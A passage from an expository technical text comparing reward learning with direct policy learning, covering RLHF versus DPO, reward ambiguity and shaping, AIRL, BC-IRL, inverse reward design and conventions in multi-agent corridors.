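The two-stage method has usually worked better in practice. This is puzzling because the reward model contains only what it learned from the preference data, so its scores for new summaries written by the policy can't add any information about what people like. The data processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that this extra step can only lose information.

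Both routes also use the same formula for the probability that a person prefers summary $\xi_1$ to summary $\xi_2$:

$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\xi_1) - r(\xi_2))}}.$$

In the two-stage route, $r$ is the reward model's score. In the simplest version of the direct route, $r$ is the policy's log-probability of the whole summary, $r_\pi(\xi) = \sum_h \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h)$. DPO also subtracts the summary's log-probability under the model that training started from.

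Suppose people prefer summary A to summary B 80% of the time. The reward model learns to score A higher than B by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness then produces summaries in proportion to $e^r$, where $r$ is the score, as in maximum entropy IRL. The policy therefore writes A four times as often as B. Learning the policy directly from the preferences sets the difference in log-probability to the same 1.39, which gives the same ratio.

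Swamy and colleagues prove in general that both routes arrive at the same policy if the reward models and the policies can express exactly the same scoring functions and optimisation is perfect on both routes. The basic theorem leaves out the starting model, and a second version includes it under further assumptions.

They then tried to recreate these conditions experimentally. Both routes used the same Pythia language models (an open family, here with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters), preference data and training algorithm. The reward model was the same network with one extra layer that produced a score. In the second stage, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers applied DPO to the best and worst. This is a simplified form of reinforcement learning, with only one batch of summaries from the policy. They measured the win rate, the share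 of comparisons in which another language model, GPT-4o, chose the policy's summary.

The two-stage route performed clearly better. It even improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same preferences, with no new human data. This shouldn't happen under the theorem's assumptions, so at least one of them must fail in practice.

### Searching fewer policies

Swamy and colleagues start from the *generation-verification gap*, which exists when judging a result is simpler than producing a good one. For example, a reader can often tell that a summary has missed the point without being able to write a better one. If a simple reward captures what people like, a learner can find it with relatively little data. Reinforcement learning then returns a policy that is optimal for that reward, so the two stages together search only the policies that are optimal for *some* simple reward. On the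 grid, that is a million policies instead of $4^{10{,}000}$.

Swamy and colleagues prove that if the second stage loses nothing, the two-stage route gives the same result as directly fitting a policy from this smaller set to the preferences. Direct training could do just as well if engineers could restrict it to those policies, but the only convenient way anyone has found to do that is to learn a reward and optimise it. In the conference version of the paper (2026), they describe the benefit as needing less data.

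This advantage does not violate the data processing inequality, because it comes from assuming that the right reward is simple rather than from the data. If that assumption is wrong, the smaller set of policies may not contain a good one.

Ng and Russell's original argument assumed that there are far fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies. In this experiment, however, the reward model and the policy were nearly identical networks, so there were as many candidates for one as for the other. Swamy and colleagues reply that large networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, even when they could also express complicated ones. Their explanation depends on this tendency. There is plenty of evidence for it, but researchers disagree about its cause.

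It also has to account for why the policy is complicated if each reward corresponds to exactly one policy. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities. For a policy that is optimal in the maximum entropy sense, these logits are a Q-function:

$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{\xi \text{ continuing from } (s,a)} e^{r(\xi)}.$$

The sum runs over every complete text that could follow token $a$. Suppose the reward is 1 if a summary mentions the writer's dog and 0 otherwise. A reward model only has to detect that mention in the finished text, but the policy has to estimate, at every word, how each possible next word affects the chance that the dog is mentioned later. That chance depends on grammar, how much space is left and everything else the summary might say.

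DPO learns something closer to a Q-function, as in IQ-Learn, although it may look like reward learning. A Q-function can be much harder to learn than a reward. In the binary-digit task, the reward depends on little more than one digit, but the optimal Q-function is a fractal, with fine detail at every scale.

### Rival explanations

Swamy and colleagues considered five other reasons why the two-stage route might win.

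| Possible reason | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Summaries from the current policy are valuable in themselves | The reward model that scores them learned from the same preferences, so they add no information |
| Direct training doesn't keep the policy close enough to the starting model | Both routes used the same penalty for moving away, and the gap remained |
| Extra samples make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of posts in the second stage barely changed the win rate |
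| Reward models make better use of varied data | The second stage still helped when every summary in the data came from one model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text | They do, but they are also more accurate on familiar text, which this doesn't explain |

This evidence varies in strength. The argument against the first reason is purely theoretical, and a sample that adds no information can still save computation, much as extra digits make it easier to solve a sudoku that already has only one solution. The experiment with extra posts tests that possibility in only one way. Swamy and colleagues accept that some of these factors may contribute, and claim only that none of them is a full explanation.

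They also give the example of a maze, where the fourth reason would be correct. To learn the reward, the learner only needs to see that people prefer paths that reach the goal without going through a wall over all other paths. To learn the policy, it needs data that ranks the directions in every cell. A wide mixture of paths is therefore enough to learn the reward quickly, but it leaves much of the policy undetermined.

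### Closing the gap on purpose

If the generation-verification gap is the cause, the two-stage route should lose its advantage when the gap closes. Swamy and colleagues first checked that judging summaries was simpler than writing them. They had a policy write many summaries and used reward models of different sizes to pick the best. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

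They then shortened the summaries to two words. With so few words, the policy hardly has to plan ahead, so producing a good summary should be about as simple as recognising one. In this setting, the second stage raised the win rate by at most about 1 point.

Another test used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary appear, in the same order, in a reference summary that a person wrote. A reward model would need the reference text to score a summary correctly, and a policy with that text could just repeat it. The second stage did not improve the score in this test. Another round of direct training raised it slightly, so the policy had not already reached its limit.

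The explanation predicts both results, but each has another possible cause. The 25 two-word summaries of a post may often have been identical, which would leave the reward model with little to rank. With ROUGE-L, the reward model doesn't have access to the reference summary for a post it hasn't seen, so it may have scored summaries poorly, in which case it would not help under any of the explanations.

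Swamy and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data, and the two-stage route stayed 10 to 12 points ahead throughout. If it leads because it needs less data, the lead should eventually disappear as data accumulates. They suggest that even the full dataset, with about 93,000 comparisons, was far too small for this to happen. That may be right, but the explanation then fits both a steady gap and a shrinking one, so the steady gap is weak evidence for it.

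### A policy that can judge but not write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge part of this account in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* One can use a policy to judge answers by measuring how much training has raised the probability of each one. Policies used this way usually rank answers less accurately than separate reward models built from the same network. A natural explanation is that a policy has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them.

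It has been proved that a policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a fixed scaling constant. If $\delta/\beta = 5$, that factor is about 150. A model that used to find the right answer once in a billion attempts could then rank answers perfectly while still finding the right one only once in about seven million.

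One test of this idea used Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Such a trip is easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. After training on pairs of correct and incorrect trips, the policy judged new ones with 99.3% accuracy and the reward model with 98.0%, but the policy could not produce a single correct trip.

Razin and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of policies as judges to their reliance on particular words. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others that could replace it, including synonyms. In a simple test, they trained a reward model and a policy to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. Both were perfect on the original answers. On paraphrased answers the reward model was still perfect, but the policy was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.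 In tests with more realistic data and six language models, reward models judged paraphrases and translations more accurately, but policies did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code.

This removes one piece of support for Swamy and colleagues. They found that reward models predicted people's preferences more accurately than policies did, and took this as a sign that the policy was learning something more complicated. The policy's reliance on particular words could explain the same result. If so, a policy with better internal handling of synonyms might catch up without a reward model.

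The main claim still holds, because it concerns how well the trained policy generates answers. In the Hamiltonian test, training directly on preferences produced a model that was excellent at judging answers but could not generate useful ones, an extreme case of the generation-verification gap. A two-stage route might not have helped either, because even a perfect reward model cannot reinforce correct trips if the policy never produces any.

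### When each route should win

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out whether learning a reward function or learning a policy should do better when the networks are too limited for the task. They first assume unlimited data and perfect training.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best behaviour** | Both routes reach it | Direct training does at least as well |
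| **Policy can't** | The two-stage route does at least as well | Either can win |

Only the lower left case favours learning a reward. The reward model learns the true reward, and the second stage then finds the best policy the limited network can express. Direct training fits the preferences as closely as that network allows, which may not give the most useful policy. In the upper right case, the policy network could have learned the right behaviour from the data, but a faulty reward model trains it towards the wrong behaviour.

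Shi and colleagues expect a policy to run out of capacity sooner than a reward model of the same size, because its logits have to combine the reward with the starting model's predictions of how texts continue. They note that engineers often get acceptable results with a small reward model but need a large policy. One well-known system from 2022 used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion.

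With limited data, learning a reward can be more accurate than learning a policy, even if both networks are large enough to represent what they have to learn. Suppose the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. In a task with two-token answers, Shi and colleagues prove that a reward learner's error can shrink like $k \log d / n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. DPO's error can't shrink faster than $d/n$, because the Q-function it has to learn involves all the features. They cite a measurement in which a good reward model used 4% to 8% of its features. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the reward learner's error would be about a third of DPO's, ignoring constants.

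That saving is useful but much smaller than the gap on the grid. The faster rate also relies on an estimator that searches for the best small set of features, which can take a lot of computation. For a more practical estimator, the guaranteed error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. At the data sizes where the limit on DPO applies, that guarantee is no better than the limit.

Their experiments with a 774-million-parameter language model agree with the theory. The two-stage route did better than DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, and worse when they froze most of the reward model instead. Reward learning also gained an advantage as they cut the training data from 9,000 comparisons to 1,000. Swamy and colleagues did not see this dependence on data, although here the researchers measured how well each method learned the reward, not the quality of the text it produced.

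The judge also has to be good enough in absolute terms. In a study of language models as judges, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to evaluate its own answers. The model learned to do this only to a limited extent, and using it as a reward model did not improve the policy. The paper concludes that the judge needs to be more capable than the policy it trains. This isn't a universal rule, since Swamy and colleagues improved a policy using judges of the same size. But a task that is easy to judge in principle may still be too hard for a particular model to judge.

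### When the policy is the shorter description

A thermostat's policy, like the shop's rule for ordering stock, is a simple rule: turn the heating on below 19 degrees. A clone only has to learn one number, while a reward-based learner would need to weigh comfort against fuel costs and model how quickly the house cools.

In many reactive tasks, the policy is simpler to learn than the reward, because the right action depends mostly on what the agent senses at that moment. Osa and colleagues describe ALVINN's driving network, which had 960 inputs, one hidden layer of five units and 30 outputs. Its total of about 5,000 connections is small enough to suggest that the mapping from road image to steering was fairly simple. A reward-based learner would have needed a way to extract features such as lane position from the images, and a model of how the vehicle responds.

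When a robot handles objects, the policy is often a simpler description of the task than the reward, which favours copying. It is hard to say which features of a scene matter to the reward, whereas a learner can model the demonstrated movements and how they vary with the situation without knowing why they work. Inferring a hidden reward often makes the solution more complex, so it should bring a definite benefit, as the learned footstep cost did on new terrain.

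A robot may have to learn a reward even when the policy would be more compact. If it learns from video, it may have no record of the demonstrator's joint movements, and so no actions to copy. It then has to infer what the demonstrator wanted to achieve.

Feng and Zhong constructed a second family of tasks in which the reward, the dynamics and the optimal policy are all easy to represent, but the value function is not. This limits the argument about logits, because a policy that always takes the best action only has to rank that action first and doesn't have to represent how much better it is than the others. Its logits have to match the true Q-function only if its probabilities also matter, as they do in the preference formula.

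The dynamics can also be the hardest part to learn. Dong and colleagues note that some parts of the state may be extremely difficult to predict but have no effect on the reward. For example, a robot in a corridor might pass a television. A planner that tried to predict everything in the camera's view would put much of its effort into predicting the programme, whereas a clone could learn to ignore the screen.

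Osa and colleagues ask whether a reward or a policy is simpler to learn. For a given task, the answer depends on how many contexts the learner has to cover. In one house, a reward is unlikely to be simpler than the thermostat's single number. Across a thousand houses with different insulation and fuel prices, copying the policy means learning a different number for each house. One weighting of comfort against cost could replace all of those numbers if the occupants share it, but the learner would still need to know how each house loses heat.

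## When a learned reward misleads in a new context

A single weighting of comfort against cost could work in a thousand houses, but only if the learner finds the right one. This is hard because many reward functions can fit the same recordings, a problem called reward ambiguity. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits every recording but gives an agent no reason to choose one action over another.

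A learner could rule out the zero reward by requiring the demonstrator's actions to be strictly better than the alternatives. But a reward of one point for each action the demonstrator took, and nothing for any other action, also meets this requirement. This reward only restates the demonstrator's policy, so an agent that optimises it in a new building will try to repeat the old actions there.

Cao and colleagues worked out how much the reward can still vary even when the learner knows the entire policy. They assume that the demonstrator chooses actions with some randomness and that the learner knows how much. The drone's grid has 400 cells and five actions, so a reward for every cell and action consists of 2,000 numbers. The five action probabilities in a cell add up to one, so each cell gives only four independent constraints on the reward, or 1,600 in total. That leaves 400 numbers free.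 The learner can assign any long-run value to each cell, and exactly one reward will produce both those values and the observed policy.

### Potential shaping

Some of this freedom is harmless. As Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain, Ng and two colleagues proved in 1999 that the best policy stays the same if one adds a *potential shaping* term to the reward:

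$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potential $\Phi$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s')$ when it enters the next state and loses $\Phi(s')$ when it leaves, and the two amounts cancel after discounting. Over a whole path, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This is the same for every path from the same starting state, so the ranking of those paths doesn't change. No other added term is guaranteed to leave optimal behaviour unchanged under all dynamics. Engineers sometimes use shaping deliberately because it can speed up learning.

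Shaping does harm when the learned reward depends only on the state and action, not on the resulting state, because the old dynamics then become part of the reward.

Suppose an agent is in one of two rooms, A or B, each with a green and a red button. Green takes the agent to B and red takes it to A, whichever room it is in. The agent earns one point for each step it spends in B, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The best policy is always to press green, which makes B worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ and A worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Using these values as the potential gives the following shaped reward.

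| Room | Button | Leads to | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Green | B | 0 | $0 + 9 - 9 = 0$ |
| A | Red | A | 0 | $0 + 8.1 - 9 = -0.9$ |
| B | Green | B | 1 | $1 + 9 - 10 = 0$ |
| B | Red | A | 1 | $1 + 8.1 - 10 = -0.9$ |

Under the shaped reward, pressing red loses 0.9 points in either room and pressing green loses none. A demonstrator with this reward would always press green, just like one who wants to be in B.

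Suppose an electrician now swaps the wires, so that green leads to A and red leads to B. An agent with the true reward presses red and spends its time in B. An agent with the shaped reward still avoids red, so it stays in A forever. It plans perfectly and its reward fits every demonstration, but it does no better than a clone. If the learner had stored the shaping term with the room the agent arrives in, the term would have changed with the wiring, and red would have been the best choice.

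When dynamics are random, reward functions can also differ by what *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) calls *S'-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible next states without changing the average. For example, a button might lead to a warm room half the time and a cold room the other half. Rewards of 1 and 1 for the two outcomes have the same average as 2 and 0, so no demonstration can distinguish them. If someone repairs the button so that it always leads to the cold room, the first reward function gives 1 and the second gives 0. Similarly, the reward for walking through a wall can have any value without affecting behaviour, but it can matter once someone puts in a door.

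### Rewards that depend only on the state

A learner whose reward can't depend on the action has no way to store "press green". Fu and colleagues built this restriction into AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning), which works like GAIL but gives the discriminator more structure:

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s), \qquad D = \frac{e^{f(s,s')}}{e^{f(s,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $D$ is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, and $\pi$ is the learner's current policy. Training fits the networks $g$ and $h$ together. Since $h$ enters the formula in the same way as a potential, it can fit the shaping while $g$ fits the reward. In the two rooms, $g$ should give B one point more reward per step than A, while $h$ learns the rooms' long-run values. The engineer then discards $h$ and trains a policy to maximise $g$ in the new environment.

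Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if the dynamics are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and chains of links join all the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some third state. The last condition fails for a walker that has to move one square at every step on a chequerboard, because from any square it can reach only squares of the other colour. With $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 0.9 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1 from that of every white one would not change the walker's behaviour. If a new context allowed it to stand still, however, the walker would have a reason to stop on a black square under the altered reward.

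The assumption that the true reward depends only on the state rules out many ordinary tasks. The shop pays for each unit it orders, and the four-legged robot in Heess and colleagues' study lost points for effort, so both rewards depend on the action. Restricting the learned reward to the state can also hurt performance even when the environment stays the same. On a simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,840 when its reward could depend on the action, slightly more than the expert, but only 892 with a state-only reward.

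When the environment did change, the restriction helped. In one experiment, a wall in a small maze forced the agent to go round on the left during training, but the opening was on the right during testing. Only the reward learned by the state-only version of AIRL consistently led the agent to the goal. The other learned rewards encouraged it to follow the old path, which was now blocked. This is close to the bench example, although the goal stayed in the same place.

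A harder test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. Fu and colleagues shrank and disabled its two front legs, then retrained it using the reward that AIRL had inferred from the healthy ant. The ant learned to turn round and crawl with its hind legs, which nobody had demonstrated. It scored 130.3, while a policy that GAIL had learned on the healthy ant scored −58.8 when moved to the damaged body without further training. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the inferred reward closed about half of the gap. Only the ant with the inferred reward had practised with its new body, but the copied policy had no reward to practise with.

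Later results suggest this success is fragile. *f-IRL* (2020) used Fu and colleagues' code for the test but could not match AIRL's published score. In *oIRL* (2020), AIRL scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg and −11.6 on an ant whose legs were all twice as long. A state-only reward removes one obstacle to transfer, but the learner still has to estimate that reward accurately in the states the new body will reach.

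### Watching the demonstrator in more than one context

Watching the demonstrator after the electrician has swapped the wires can also rule out "press green". A demonstrator who wants to be in B switches to red, which is inconsistent with the shaped reward. Under Cao and colleagues' assumptions, knowing the demonstrator's policy for both wirings determines the reward of each room and button up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts in different environments.

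Cao and colleagues' method gives a reliable answer only when the contexts differ enough, because it solves a set of equations and errors grow when the equations are nearly the same. Suppose the toll road saves 3 minutes on one trip and 3.1 minutes on another. To find the minute penalty $m$, the learner subtracts one trip's log-odds from the other's and divides by the 0.1-minute difference in savings. An error of 0.1 in the log-odds difference shifts $m$ by 1, five times its true value of 0.2. When the savings are 3 and 8 minutes, the same error shifts $m$ by only 0.02.

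How many contexts a learner needs depends largely on who chooses them. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward into a part that stays the same across tasks, such as courtesy to other drivers, and a known part that belongs to the current task, such as getting into a parking space. Only the permanent part has to be inferred. If the learner can design the tasks, it can do this by binary search:

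1. In every state, offer the person a choice between staying there for ever and leaving for a reference state worth 0.
2. Add a known bonus or penalty to each state.
3. See where the person stays. In those states, the unknown reward plus the bonus is at least 0, and elsewhere it is at most 0.
4. Adjust the bonuses to the middle of the remaining ranges and repeat.

If every reward lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are. The demonstrations narrow the range of each reward in the same way that the walker's detours narrowed the range of $w$. But each demonstration has to cover every state, and few people would agree to act in the series of artificial environments this requires.

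Usually the learner can't choose its tasks. In Amin and colleagues' method for this case, the learner keeps a region of possible rewards and acts on the one at its centre, which is its best current guess. The person gives a demonstration only when the result is noticeably worse than what they would have done, and the learner uses each demonstration to cut away at least half of the region. With $d$ unknown weights and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, the learner makes at most on the order of $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$ mistakes, even if an adversary chooses the tasks.

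The learner may never find the true reward this way. If the same task comes up every day, it can keep repeating the first demonstration without making another mistake. It has to learn about a weight only when it gets a task where that weight matters. This standard is reasonable for an assistant that someone supervises, but it assumes the early mistakes are tolerable and the supervisor notices them.

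### Rewards that stay close to the demonstrated path

Even when the dynamics stay the same, a learned reward can be of little use in states that nobody demonstrated. Maximum entropy methods raise the reward where the demonstrator went and lower it where the learner's policy goes instead. If the reward is a flexible network without well-chosen features, it may just reward being on the demonstrator's path.

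Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *BC-IRL* with an agent that had to reach the centre of a plane, using four demonstrations from different starting points. AIRL learned a reward that was high along the four paths, which formed an X, and low everywhere else. An agent that started between the arms of the X got no indication of which way to go.

Their own method first improves the learner's policy slightly by reinforcement learning under the current reward. It then compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's, as in behavioural cloning, and works backwards through the policy update to find the change in the *reward* that would bring the actions closer. The policy explores as it learns, so the reward has to guide it over a wider area. On the plane, the method produced a bowl-shaped reward that improved steadily towards the centre from every side.

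Agents trained on this reward from new starting points finished an average of 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.53 for agents trained on AIRL's reward. With three times as much training, the agent using AIRL's reward came within 0.08 of the goal. AIRL's reward therefore peaked near the goal, and its main weakness was that it gave the agent too little guidance toward that peak. A planner that could search the whole plane would have needed less guidance.

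Szot and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm. In the 100 demonstrations, the arm reached for goals inside a cube with 20-centimetre sides, and the tests used larger cubes.

| Side of the test cube | BC-IRL reward, new training | AIRL reward, new training | Cloned policy, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 35% |

In the middle row, both rewards transferred far better than the clone. In the largest cube, which has about 20 times the volume of the original, BC-IRL succeeded more than twice as often as AIRL, which did no better than the clone. The agents using learned rewards again had the advantage of training in the new setting. BC-IRL's original policy succeeded 48% of the time in the largest cube without further training, so more than half of BC-IRL's lead over the clone came from training there. But AIRL's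 agent also trained there and gained nothing from it, so the quality of the reward mattered too.

### Averaging over every reward that fits

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider a learner that has only one set of demonstrations and no reason to restrict the reward. They prefer to choose the policy that does best on average over all the rewards that fit the demonstrations. The learner could instead pick any one of those rewards, but it might pick the wrong one. It could also plan for the worst case among them, but that can make it too cautious.

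A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so the policy with the best average return across the candidate reward functions is also the best policy for the average reward. If half the candidates give an action 4 points and the other half give it 10, the agent can plan with 7.

The candidate rewards need some limit, because rewards that fit can be arbitrarily large. Lazzati and Metelli show that if every number can range from −1 to 1, a reward drawn at random from that range is more likely to make some policies optimal than others. They instead limit the long-run values and how much worse an action can be than the best one. They prove that every policy the demonstrator might follow can then be explained by an equally large set of rewards, apart from policies that almost never take some action.

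With this choice, the average reward has a simple formula. If the demonstrator always acts optimally, then in every state the demonstrator visited it is

$$\bar r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the demonstrator takes } a \text{ in } s,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the demonstrator acts with some randomness, following maximum causal entropy, the average is $\log\pi(a \mid s)$. Either way, the average is the demonstrator's policy written as a reward. In the two rooms it favours green, and after the electrician's visit the agent sits in room A. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that Fu and colleagues had already found that the logarithmic version can fail in new environments.

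An agent that plans with this average behaves slightly differently from a clone. It may skip a demonstrated action now to reach a state where it can repeat several later, and it can obey a new constraint, such as a closed area. But when Lazzati and Metelli reversed the controls in a small grid world, the agent still mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions.

The formula gives every policy equal weight, though Lazzati and Metelli don't suggest that real experts' rewards are spread out this way. They also assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions, and the method so far works only for small tabular problems. The formula is still a useful benchmark for Ng and Russell's claim that the reward is the most transferable description of a task. A learner with one set of demonstrations and no preference among policies has no better guide to new dynamics than the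 recorded actions. The successful transfers all relied on something more, such as a limit on what the reward could depend on, demonstrations from a second context, or well-chosen features. With that help, a learned reward can produce behaviour that copying could not, like the damaged ant's crawl. Ng and Russell's claim holds for the demonstrator's true reward, but a learner watching one task can recover much less than the claim implies.

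### Misjudging the demonstrator

More contexts can't correct a wrong assumption about how the demonstrator makes decisions. Someone who always presses green might want to be in B and choose well, or want to be in A and always choose the worst action available. Under either explanation, they would press red after the electrician swaps the wires. Their behaviour would also be the same in every other environment, because minimising a reward is the same as maximising its opposite. The learner can reject the second explanation only by assuming that people usually act in their own interests.

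Ordinary human weaknesses are harder to deal with. Suppose a demonstrator takes a snack worth 1 point instead of walking three steps to a meal worth 2. This is the right choice for an impatient person with $\gamma = 0.7$, for whom the meal is worth $2 \times 0.7^3 \approx 0.69$. A learner that assumes $\gamma = 0.9$ mistakes this impatience for a dislike of the meal and concludes that the meal can't be worth more than $1/0.9^3 \approx 1.37$. In a new place, the meal is one step away and the snack is worth 1.3. The demonstrator would walk, because $2 \times 0.7 = 1.4$, but the learner takes the snack, because it values the meal at no more than $1.37 \times 0.9 \approx 1.23$.

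Demonstrators' ignorance can mislead a learner in the same way. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) simulates 20 demonstrators in a grid world with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knows about only one portal, so most recordings of any given portal show someone walking past it. A maximum entropy learner tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, so it can easily infer that portals are not worth using.

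Their method makes the weaker assumption that each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return by no more than a given limit. It keeps only the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's limit. If someone gains a lot by using a portal, a reward that makes portals worthless would put that person too far below the optimum. Each new demonstrator can therefore rule out candidate rewards, even if nobody in the group is close to optimal.

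Kim and colleagues took the behaviour that is best under the true reward and measured how far it fell short of optimal under each inferred reward, so 0 is a perfect score. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, their method improved from 0.389 to 0.043, while the maximum entropy learner improved only from 0.564 to 0.550. They found a similar pattern with a small language model that learned arithmetic from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five tools.

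However, someone has to supply the limits. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, and one that is too loose excludes almost nothing. Kim and colleagues suggest treating unknown limits as settings to tune. They also needed a baseline policy clearly worse than the demonstrators to help choose among the remaining rewards. They ran all their tests in the environment the demonstrations came from, so the results show that the method works with imperfect demonstrators but not that its rewards transfer to other environments.

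### Optimising a reward that is slightly wrong

A planner with small errors in its learned reward searches for the plan with the highest score, so it tends to choose plans whose scores are too high because of those errors. This is worse than the effect of small random errors in a clone, which cause small random mistakes, at least until they compound.

Suppose a planner compares ten equally good plans, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring plan will look about 1.5 points better than it is. With 10,000 such plans, it will look about 3.9 points better. If we add a correctly scored plan that really is 2 points better than the rest, the planner will usually choose it over the ten but almost never over the 10,000, so a more thorough search makes the result worse. New contexts add to the problem because they contain plans that nobody could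 have checked against the demonstrations.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied this problem for hand-written rewards. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, so the engineer doesn't think about lava. When the robot later meets lava, the reward has no sensible value for it, and the quickest route may lead across the lava.

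They treat the written reward as evidence about what the engineer wants. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the engineer wrote down, $w^*$ the weights they really have in mind, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. The engineer is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour there:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, E[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big).$$

Here $\xi$ is the path the robot takes in training when it follows $\tilde w$, $\phi(\xi)$ contains the path's features, and $\beta$ measures how good the engineer is at choosing weights. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from $\tilde w$ to the possible values of $w^*$. No training map had lava, so every weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour, and the robot remains uncertain about that weight. It then plans for the worst of the plausible weights and goes round the lava.

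In one of their approximations, the robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, then runs maximum entropy IRL on that behaviour as if it were a set of demonstrations. So even a reward that an engineer has written out in full counts only as evidence about good behaviour in the training environment, and an inferred reward deserves at least as much caution.

In simulation, the robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate feature for each type of terrain. When two sensors that had always agreed in training began to disagree, it went to the target that both recognised. The method still worked well when the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each cell and the engineer had fitted the reward directly to them. It did noticeably worse when the engineer had based the reward on a classifier that sorted cells into the known types. The robot then had to find rewards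 on the raw measurements that reproduced the behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, and estimate how uncertain those rewards were.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a robot avoids everything unfamiliar, so it would also walk round a pot of gold. The walker example shows a milder form of this problem. A cautious walker who knows only that $w$ is between 0 and 3 would take a seven-step detour on the right, because passing on the left could cost as much as 8. The demonstrator, with $w = 2$, would go left at a cost of 6.

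Planning for the worst case also requires an alternative to compare each plan with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three, and the robot's typical behaviour in training worked best. The robot therefore tends to stay close to that behaviour when the reward is uncertain. This protects it from the worst errors in the reward, but it gives up some of the flexibility that was the reason for inferring a reward.

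## Conventions among several agents: which side to pass on

In the worked example, the other walker kept to the same path whatever the learner did. In a real corridor, both people choose which side to pass on, and the best choice for each depends on what the other does.

Suppose the corridor has two lanes and each walker picks one as they approach. Their reward depends only on speed and safety. Both lanes are equally fast, and each walker loses 100 points if they collide. Because they face each other, they take different lanes if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left. Otherwise they collide.

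| | Walker B keeps right | Walker B keeps left |
|---|---|---|
| **Walker A keeps right** | 0 for both | −100 for both |
| **Walker A keeps left** | −100 for both | 0 for both |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. For two people walking towards each other, "both keep right" is one equilibrium and "both keep left" is another. In a third, each walker picks a side at random and they collide half the time. This one is unlikely to last, because as soon as one side becomes slightly more common, everyone does better by keeping to it. A convention is the equilibrium that a group has settled on.

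An agent that has learned this reward perfectly still doesn't know which lane to take. If it plans to keep left and joins a group that keeps right, it will collide with the walkers it meets. It fails because it doesn't know the other walkers' policy, which is part of the dynamics, not because the reward is ambiguous.

### The Sidewalk Problem

*The Sidewalk Problem* (Isele and Fujimura, 2018) turns this encounter into a benchmark. Two agents' shortest paths to their goals cross, so at least one agent has to leave its shortest path. The setting is a *stochastic game*, or Markov game, which extends an MDP to several agents. The next state depends on every agent's action, and each agent has its own reward. An agent loses 0.01 for each step and 0.5 for hitting a wall or the other agent, and gains 0.5 for reaching its goal. In the cooperative version, it gains another 0.5 when the other agent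 reaches its goal.

None of these terms depends on which side the agents pass on. If two policies work well together in a symmetrical corridor, their mirror images work equally well. Isele and Fujimura point out that agents don't need to react to each other if they know each other's policies, for example that both will move to their left.

In the grid version of the benchmark, how a learner behaved depended on the partner it trained with. A learner trained beside a randomly moving agent often managed to avoid that agent and reach the goal. A learner trained beside a planner, which steered clear of the learner, tended to go straight to its goal and leave the planner to get out of the way.

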